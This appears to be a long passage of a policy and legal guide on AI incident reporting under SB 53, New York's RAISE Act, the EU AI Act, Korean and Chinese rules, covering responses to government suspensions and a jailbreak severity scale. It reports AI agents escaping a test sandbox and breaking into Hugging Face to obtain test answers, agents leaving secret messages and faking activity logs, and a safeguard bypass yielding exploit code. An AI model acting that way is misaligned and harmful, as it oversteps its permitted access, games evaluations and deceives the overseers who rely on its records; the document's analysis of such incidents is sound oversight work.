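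The Act is less clear about how much harm must result when a catastrophic risk materialises. For example, an autonomous cyberattack might threaten hundreds of lives but kill three people. The natural reading is that the harm itself must exceed 50 victims or $1 billion, but the Act requires only "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A developer that learned of three such deaths would be unwise to rely on the natural reading.

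Much falls outside the list, including the case of Marlow, the hypothetical health chatbot. Its wrong doses put a child in hospital, which is a bodily injury. But nobody had touched the model's weights, and the company could still correct Marlow or switch it off, so it had not lost control in any ordinary sense. Marlow's case would still fall outside the list if the child had died. The case of the man who fell ill because his clinic had lost its translator is even further from the definition, because the model was off.

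SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident. This definition includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage, and it covers smaller models. An employee may therefore have legal protection for raising an event that the company has no duty to report.

### The exclusions, including federal activity

Some risks don't count as catastrophic whatever their size. One exclusion covers information a model provides if the public can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 by saying that the software flaws it identified were already known, and that other public AI models could find them too. Only the first point could help Anthropic qualify for this exclusion, because another AI model doesn't count as an alternative source.

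SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This protects the developer of a sound model when a badly built product that uses it fails.

After an American suspension, the exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" is the most likely to come up. It stops the government's own lawful conduct from counting as a catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to report those deaths as harm from a catastrophic risk.

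The exclusion doesn't cover whatever went wrong before the government acted. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was federal activity, but the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was not, so Anthropic had to class the weakness as if there had been no order. The exclusion also doesn't affect the two kinds of incident that don't depend on catastrophic risk. If thieves stole a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, the developer would have to report the incident even if a federal agency had suspended the model the same day.

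No court has ruled on whether the June order was "lawful", but Anthropic can class the event without a ruling. Even an unlawful order isn't one of the four kinds of incident, and switching a model off doesn't make it do any of the things that a catastrophic risk requires. There is no exclusion for foreign governments, but xAI didn't need one for Indonesia's block, for the same reason.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. An export licence requirement doesn't obviously prevent a company from sending a short report to a state office, but a secrecy clause might. A developer that signs a federal contract to end a suspension should therefore check whether it can still report to California.

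### Grok and Fable 5 under the California test

| Kind of incident | Grok images, January 2026 | Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | Fact that would make it reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, with death or injury | Users requested pictures; no sign that they reached the weights | Researchers obtained answers, not weights | An intruder reached the weights and someone was injured as a result |
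| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Grok did none of the required things | No known harm | The model carried out a large attack or crime without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Grok did what users asked | Fable 5 answered requests it should have refused; no known injury | The model acted outside its developer's control and someone was hurt |
| Deceiving the developer | No sign that Grok deceived xAI | No sign that Fable 5 deceived Anthropic | The model hid its actions from monitoring in a way that showed much greater catastrophic risk |

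Neither event was reportable on the public facts. The Grok event would not be reportable however many victims there were. Some women may well have suffered serious psychological injury, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether "serious injury" includes it. But thousands of users making separate requests are hard to describe as a single incident. The users were also directing Grok themselves, and making a sexual image isn't among the crimes the definition names.

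Extortion is one of the acts SB 53 covers, so xAI would have had to report it if Grok had begun threatening the people in the images on its own initiative and the harm had been large enough. A developer reviewing the Grok case under SB 53 should therefore look for signs that the model acted independently, as well as counting images.

Harm is the obvious fact missing in the Fable 5 case, but harm alone might not bring the case under SB 53. The government feared that a foreign intelligence service would use the model for hacking. If trained officers directed each step of an attack, the attack could do enormous damage and still fall outside the law. For SB 53 to apply, Anthropic's records would have to show that Fable 5 ran the attack with little or no supervision, or that one of the other three kinds of incident had occurred.

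Deception is the only one of the four that requires no harm, so it is the most relevant to a suspension over a safety weakness. In the June case, people got past a safeguard, but there is no public evidence that the model itself hid anything from Anthropic.

California officials have since applied the definition to a more alarming event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

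The exclusion for safety evaluations in California's AI law covers only tests designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates it by attributing the gap partly to an express exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They found it harder to tell whether the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. In July they also couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

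In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than the public had when Snow spoke, so his answer is a weak guide to how California would treat a similar case now. His answer still suggests that Cal OES would not have required a report about Fable 5, whose bypass involved no break-in and no known deception by the model.

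### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposed no duty in either case because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original set a $100 million threshold for the cost of training a model. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed that text and adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

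The amended Act has the same four kinds of incident, definition of catastrophic risk and exclusion for lawful federal activity as California's law. If the Grok images or the Fable 5 bypass happened again in 2027, New York would class the event the same way California would. The two laws differ in when the duty starts, which models it covers and who can change it.

In California, the developer's reporting deadline runs from when it discovers a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is shorter and can start earlier, once the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A suspension order could supply such facts. If a government's letter described an injury and included logs of a model acting outside its developer's control, the developer could not wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. A letter that only asserted a danger, as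 Commerce's apparently did, would not be enough.

New York's Act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that has switched a model off everywhere might argue that it no longer deploys or operates the model in New York. That argument is weak if the incident happened while New Yorkers were still using the model, and weaker still if staff in the state helped to develop it.

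Unlike California, New York also defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental organisation, so a public agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer there. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, and it has no counterpart to California's clause on federal contracts. These differences are unlikely to change how most suspensions are classed.

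The power to change the rules could matter more. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office might try to use this power to require notice of a suspension or a serious safeguard failure without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

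On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law similar to California's and New York's, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Arnold and Llerena say that it defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a developer can reuse its California classification in Illinois. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and some duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

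### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes. Its duties for "high-performance" AI start at the same amount of training computation as California's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as a cumulative total of at least 10^26 operations. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it in operations per second, which measures speed and appears to be a mistake.

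Computing power alone may not determine whether the duties apply. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. The risk criterion would fit the Grok images much better than anything in SB 53 does.

Operators of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry on how they have done so. This is mainly a duty to account for safety measures, so a suspension alone would not trigger a report, though it is less clear whether the event behind it would. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft government notice that adds rules on incident management and reporting within set times. A developer should check the final notice before deciding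 that a safeguard failure needs no separate report. Even if none is required, the developer would find it hard to give an honest account of its risk management without mentioning a weakness serious enough to cause a suspension.

The Korean act also lets the science minister inspect a company and order a suspension or a correction. The next Korean suspension of an AI service may therefore come from the science ministry under AI law, rather than from the privacy commission that acted against DeepSeek.

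China's network security rules apply to AI companies only as network operators. The measures that took effect on 1 November 2025 define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, with negative effects on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software defect, human factors or a natural disaster, according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). All network operators in China, including foreign ones, must report incidents above a certain size. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of one that affects the personal information of more than a million citizens.

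Under this definition, a data leak like ChatGPT's in March 2023 would be reportable if it happened in China on a large enough scale. The Grok images would not be reportable, because they harmed the people shown but did not damage the network. A bypass with no consequences, like the one in Fable 5, would not be reportable either, because the definition requires harm.

A suspension abroad normally doesn't damage networks in China, so DeepSeek would have had nothing to report under these measures when Italy and South Korea acted against it. A Chinese company whose service failed because it depended on a suspended foreign model might have to report the failure, since the definition covers harm to business applications and doesn't require an attack. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main reporting duties are in China's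 laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information rather than in these measures.

### The argument over high thresholds

High reporting thresholds reduce paperwork for companies and the number of minor reports officials receive. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't aim to capture every security breach involving an AI company. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Not every national suspension is proof of a grave event, either. The Philippines blocked Grok partly because its neighbours had.

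There is also a case for caution while the technology is changing quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) warns that governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed. But it treats this as a reason to gather more evidence, and it calls on California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

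SB 53 supplies little of that information. Arnold and Llerena object that a government hardly needs a report to learn of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. They add that a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until someone has investigated. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

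The argument about burden is also weaker than it looks, because California's form requires only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and keeping the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. The brief reports would cover events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or reveal a failure of safety or security. The Fable 5 bypass would probably qualify as a safety failure. The Grok images might too, although Arnold and Llerena were mainly concerned with severe risks.

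In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to broaden its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposed change would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have covered Grok or Fable 5, because both were already in public use when the problems came to light.

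On 18 November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53 is unchanged.

Lowering the law's numerical thresholds would not have made the event behind either suspension reportable. If the threshold were five victims instead of 50, Grok would still have done none of the things the law's definition requires, and Fable 5 would still have hurt nobody. Lawmakers could cover Grok only by adding a new kind of harm to a law about catastrophes, when laws on privacy, child protection and online platforms already deal with the kind of images Grok produced. Covering Fable 5 would only require making serious safeguard failures reportable even when they cause no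 harm. That change is easier to justify, because the California legislature named AI-enabled hacking among its reasons for passing SB 53.

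## Responding to the order under the developer's safety framework

Even when no incident law requires a report, as with the Claude Fable 5 bypass, a suspended developer still has to respond to the suspension and repair the fault. It will turn to its safety framework, which may contain little about government orders.

### What the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

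Anthropic has two frameworks. The better known, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

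The main text of the policy doesn't define "incident" or include a procedure for responding to a government order. It mentions export controls only as a reason for leaving information out of a published report. Its capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, so a hacking bypass like the one in June doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

Anthropic relies on a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Anthropic says the framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company responds to safety incidents. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no incident procedure.

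OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of that document, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides.

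SB 53 requires every large frontier developer, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but this covers only the four narrow kinds of incident that the law defines. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said that it might notify law enforcement, cut off users or temporarily shut down a system if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it aimed to inform governments about models posing a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both passages concern a company warning a government, not a government suspending a company's service. Meta's February 2025 framework left the approval of models to a leadership team.

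All five companies have since updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the new versions more complete but sometimes unclear about who has the authority to decide. That is a serious gap during a suspension. The June order took effect immediately, leaving no time for a committee to draft and review a risk assessment.

A developer can fill the gap with a short annex to its framework. The annex should name the person who receives orders, the on-call person authorized to switch off a model, and the person authorized to approve its return. These instructions could also go in the section on readiness for serious incidents in METR's (2025) template framework, which is built from the requirements of the Code and SB 53.

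### From the order to the internal record

The response has eight steps: confirm what the order covers, comply, preserve the logs, open an internal incident record, investigate the underlying event, correct it, have someone test the correction, and restore the service in stages. The first four should overlap and may all have to happen within hours.

The developer should confirm the order's scope by writing to the issuing authority and listing the products, versions, countries and people it believes the order covers. Products can share a model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and cloud companies may sell access to the same model under separate contracts. The developer should also check whether the order restricts its own staff, as the June order did.

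The developer then has to decide how widely to suspend the service. Blocking one country is usually enough when the order concerns people in that country. If the order depends on something the developer can't check, such as nationality, the developer may have to cut off everyone and then negotiate a narrower restriction. It should record which users it cut off because the order required it to, and which it cut off because it couldn't separate them from the users the order covered.

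A narrow order also leaves the developer to decide whether to keep the service running elsewhere. When Indonesia blocked Grok, the same image generator was still available in most of the world. A developer that confirms the fault should decide under its own rules whether to switch off the faulty function everywhere. Signatories of the Code have promised to make such decisions.

A company can comply with the order and still contest it. Anthropic switched off both models and said publicly the same evening that it disagreed. It could also have applied for the licence or gone to court. Refusing to comply during the dispute is much riskier, because it can bring penalties and will probably make the authority less willing to discuss a staged return. In most cases the company should comply, state its objections in writing, and keep the lawyers who contest the order separate from the engineers who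 investigate the fault. Otherwise the engineers may feel pressure to find that nothing was wrong.

Preserving the logs is urgent because many companies delete them automatically. Anthropic has a 30-day limit on keeping Fable 5 customers' data, so records from the launch on 9 June would have expired on 9 July, eight days after the public got the model back, unless the company had paused deletion. A developer should pause deletion on the day of the order. It should also save the exact version of everything that produced the outputs, because a log of a harmful answer is much less useful if nobody can rebuild the system that gave it. This includes the model, its standing instructions, the filters and their settings, and any database that the system consulted.

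Some evidence is legally sensitive. A limit on data processing, like the Italian one, also covers storage, so the company should ask the authority to confirm that it may keep logs as evidence, and then restrict access to them. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so the company should ask the police how to handle them. It should also keep the prompts, times and account records that show how users made the images.

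The internal record should have separate entries for the underlying event, any harm, the government's measure and the loss of service, each with its own start time and evidence. It should also separate what the authority alleges from what the company has confirmed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns against confusing incident response with incident reporting and information sharing, because they serve different purposes. The same record can supply facts for all three, but engineers need every detail, a regulator needs what the law requires, and other developers mainly need to know how the safeguard failed.

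### Investigating without destroying the evidence

The investigators should try to reproduce the outputs that worried the government, find out why the system produced them, and search for other people who got similar results. That search can easily miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes different events, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had misconfigured and left connected to the internet.

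Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as severe. The first search had been quick because Anthropic reasonably wanted to disclose the incidents soon, but it could correct its count only because it still had the older transcripts.

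Once the provider of a high-risk AI system has reported a serious incident, Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Finding the cause of an error can conflict with pressure to fix it quickly. Suppose the ministry that suspended Marlow, the hypothetical health chatbot, wants proof within two days that the chatbot no longer quotes adult doses for children. An engineer could rewrite the standing instructions in an hour. But if the company overwrites the old version, nobody may ever find out whether the instructions, the model or the drug database caused the error, and it could return with the next update.

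The rule should cause little delay, because the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. Read literally, it restricts only investigations that alter the system, and a pure repair may not count as an investigation. A careful provider would still inform the authorities before a repair, since repairs can destroy the same evidence. It can save a complete copy of the faulty version, tell the authorities what it is about to change, and make the change minutes later.

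The fix is more urgent if people can still reach the service. If the company has switched it off for everyone, it can spend a day saving evidence without putting users at further risk, although the delay costs money and inconveniences customers. If a government has only blocked the service on its own networks, people elsewhere are still exposed, and stopping the harm comes first. Turning off the faulty function is then often the best immediate measure, because it protects people and leaves the function intact for investigators.

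Article 73 probably won't bind anyone until December 2027, and Article 55, which sets the duty for systemic-risk models, has no equivalent rule about altering the model. Chatbot providers would still be wise to follow Article 73's rule, because they will need the same evidence if they have to explain the event to the AI Office, a court or the authority that suspended them.

### Correcting, testing and returning

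The developer can change a filter, rewrite the system's standing instructions, remove a function or retrain the model. Filters and instructions are quick to change, but changing them may stop only the reported examples. Retraining can address the cause, but it takes longer and can change the model's behaviour in unrelated ways.

No correction will stop every bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A developer should therefore not promise a government that nobody will get past its safeguards again, but it can promise to block the reported technique and close variants, look for new bypasses and respond to them within a set time.

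The test should cover the original technique, variations the engineers haven't seen, and ordinary requests, since a filter that blocks everything would pass the first two parts. The developer's own staff can test fastest, but they know the fix too well and want it to work. An outside evaluator is more credible, and a result from a government tester, such as CAISI in the June case, may also persuade the authority that issued the order. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, so that outside researchers could submit new bypasses of Fable 5.

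The authority's conditions determine the earliest date the service can return, and they range from Italy's dated list of measures to Indonesia's written commitment. Subject to those conditions, the developer can restore access to everyone at once or, as Anthropic did, group by group. A staged return works best when the developer learns something from each group before adding the next. The developer should decide in advance which results would halt the return, such as a confirmed new bypass or a sharp rise in harmless requests being blocked, and who may switch the service off again.

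Other developers may benefit from knowing about the flaw once it is fixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

### When the Model Report needs an update

Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the AI Office's Code must give the Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one.

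In Europe, a near miss can therefore require a company to update its Model Report even though nobody has to report it as a serious incident. If the report relied on filters to keep users from getting dangerous help with hacking, and a bypass showed that they could still get it, the company would have to update the report even if nobody had used the bypass. A near miss that didn't undermine the company's reasoning probably wouldn't require an update. Because of the words "or a similar one", competitors whose filters work the same way may also have to re-examine their own reports.

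The company must complete the update within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for it, and must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. For example, if Anthropic had confirmed an update on Tuesday 30 June 2026, the report would have been due by Tuesday 7 July.

A stricter rule applies if a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary. The company must then finish the update before it releases the change. A tighter filter should rarely require an update, because it doesn't weaken the case that the model is safe. Retraining might, if it also gave the model new abilities. A company that plans to end a suspension by retraining the model should allow time for the extra assessment.

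In the June case, the answer depends on whether the bypass materially undermined Anthropic's reasons for considering Fable 5 acceptably safe. Anthropic's account suggests it did not, since the company says the technique gave access only to low-risk behaviour. A company that reaches this conclusion should record its reasons. In any case, the Code requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with some exceptions, and the next update would be a good place to describe the event and the new classifier.

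### Scoring a safeguard bypass

A shared measure of severity would make many of these decisions easier. When it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, Anthropic proposed scoring bypasses, which it calls jailbreaks, on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique helps with;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
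- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The proposal followed from how Fable 5's filters work. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what it calls a safety margin. A minor bypass gets a user only into this margin, a narrow harmful bypass unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic said all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by then were minor.

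After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. An assessor adds up the scores on the four criteria to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it.

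Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer should therefore date each score and list the tools it used for comparison.

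The published facts, including a security expert's opinion, allow a rough score for the June finding. Anthropic showed the government's report to the expert, Katie Moussouris. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not pay her, and she thought the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests of the kind that help people find and fix bugs.

| Criterion | What the published account shows | Likely score |
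|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws; no evidence about other kinds of attack | Low, but above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | The prompts resembled ordinary defensive requests; the number of attempts is not public | Unclear, possibly high |
| Discoverability | Amazon's report was confidential, but others might think of similar requests | Unclear |

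On these facts the finding is CJS-0, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. But Anthropic is judging its own case. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests, and drafted the scale after the government had acted against it. The rule that scoring stops when other models can do the same thing also matches the defence Anthropic had been making since the first evening.

The score also covers only the examples in Amazon's report. A fairer test would use the same technique on targets that weaker models can't handle. If Fable 5 succeeded, the capability gain would no longer be zero, and the other three criteria would count. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to know whether it would succeed.

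Anthropic said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, but in one case the bypass produced exploit code. The company's later draft lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5 to block, so "routine" is too mild a description even if that code was trivial.

The Responsible Scaling Policy describes a similar argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, that a developer's models add little risk because other companies' models already pose the same risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's regular published assessment of its models. The rule doesn't cover individual bypasses, but it is a sensible precedent. Someone other than the product's managers should approve a score of zero that depends on what competitors' models can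 do.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four criteria a solid foundation but criticises the scale for ignoring where a model is used. The same bypass is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide which flaws to fix first, and research found this no better than choosing at random. The newsletter also argues that a scale run by the companies it judges will lack credibility, and would prefer one run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Its author helped to found OWASP's rival scoring system, so this preference isn't neutral either, but the point about credibility still holds.

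AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes the related complaint that AI companies dispute how severe outsiders' findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. If bypasses are that common, companies will need a way to rank them, and outsiders a way to challenge the ranking.

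Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. This makes the scale less of an Anthropic project, but AI developers still control it. Anthropic's draft also covers only hacking, so it can't be used to rank the Grok images or Marlow's wrong doses. A low score doesn't settle any legal question, because no incident law refers to the scale.

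### How responses go wrong

Some companies treat a suspension as a public relations matter. The signs are that the communications team holds the only copy of the order, the company published a statement before asking the authority for the outputs, and the internal record consists mostly of press lines. Early statements also tend to be incomplete. Anthropic's first account of the bypass, for example, did not mention the exploit code. A company that calls an event trivial on the first day makes it awkward for its engineers to conclude otherwise.

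Good engineers can easily make the mistake of fixing the fault before recording it, because they want to help. Signs of this mistake are that nobody can reproduce the original output, or that the oldest saved version of the system is newer than the government's screenshots. The company may then have a working service without knowing why it failed. If this has happened, the company should tell the authority what it changed and when, and try to rebuild the old version from backups.

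The last common failure is to close the incident record when access returns. A record that ends on the same day as the suspension is a warning sign, especially if nobody is responsible for the commitments that fall due later. When ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI still had to introduce real age checks, and the investigation that led to its fine was still open. The record should stay open until the company has searched the logs, carried out its commitments and checked that the correction still works after the next model update.

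## Filing the reports: deadlines, contents and worked examples

A company can take the facts for a report from its internal record, but it must then work out which authorities to report to and by when. Deadlines for first reports range from one to fifteen days, and each set of rules counts those days from a different point.

### Deadlines and recipients

The deadlines below come from Article 73 of the AI Act (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office's Code of Practice, the California Legislature's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Each deadline applies only if the event meets the definition in the same rules.

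| Rules | Recipient | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, probably from December 2027) | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | 2 days: critical infrastructure or widespread infringement; 10 days: death; 15 days: other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident | A complete report if the first was incomplete; no fixed date |
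| Code of Practice (systemic-risk models) | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2 days: critical infrastructure; 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days: death; 15 days: other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | Optional amended report |
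| New York (from 1 January 2027) | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | Optional amended report |
| California and New York, imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | None specified |

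The European periods are maximums, so a provider that knows the cause on day three shouldn't wait until day fifteen. Under Article 73, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects this.

The Code's reporting deadlines apply to companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. Other providers of systemic-risk models must report "without undue delay" under Article 55, which sets no deadline in days. A provider that hasn't signed would still struggle to defend taking much longer than its competitors have promised.

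The right recipient for a report isn't always obvious. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, makes an exception for critical infrastructure. A company that uses its own model in software for running a power grid would therefore normally report to a national authority. It has only two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, so it should identify the right authority in advance.

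### When each clock starts

Reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows about the incident and its model's part in it, so they seldom run from the date of the government's order. The company may have known for weeks by then. Suppose a mother wrote to the support desk of Marlow, the hypothetical health chatbot, on 3 May to say that its advice had put her child in hospital, and the ministry suspended Marlow on 20 May. If her message made the company aware of a serious incident, a 15-day deadline expired on 18 May, two days before the order.

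An order can also arrive before the company knows of anything reportable. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026 gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, so the company could hardly have learned of an injury from it. The order's date is the right starting point for the deadline when the order gives the company its first solid information about a reportable harm, for example by attaching a hospital record and the chatbot's answers.

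The AI Act doesn't define "aware". European data protection authorities take the same word in the GDPR to mean reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, which is a sensible guide here. That standard allows a short check of whether a complaint is genuine, but not a full investigation. Support staff should pass on any message about an injury the day they receive it, because a regulator may well decide that the company became aware when they did.

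Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be after it learns of the injury. If a provider reads on Monday that a start-up's app has injured someone, and learns on Friday that the app runs on its model, it can count from Friday. It can't wait for proof that the model caused the injury, because the Code also covers cases where the provider suspects this "with reasonable likelihood".

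California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. New York's rule gives two starting points joined by "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. That would make the "reasonable belief" test almost pointless, so the safe course is to count from whichever came first.

For deadlines set in hours, the company should record the time and time zone as well as the date. If it learns the facts at 4 p.m. on a Friday in New York, a 72-hour deadline falls at 4 p.m. on Monday, and most of the time before it is a weekend.

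### What a report contains

The Code lists nine items of information:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
2. the harm and the victims or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material showing how the model was involved;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do;
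8. an analysis of the root cause, including the outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or that someone got round;
9. related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. If the company doesn't yet know something, it should say so in the report. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

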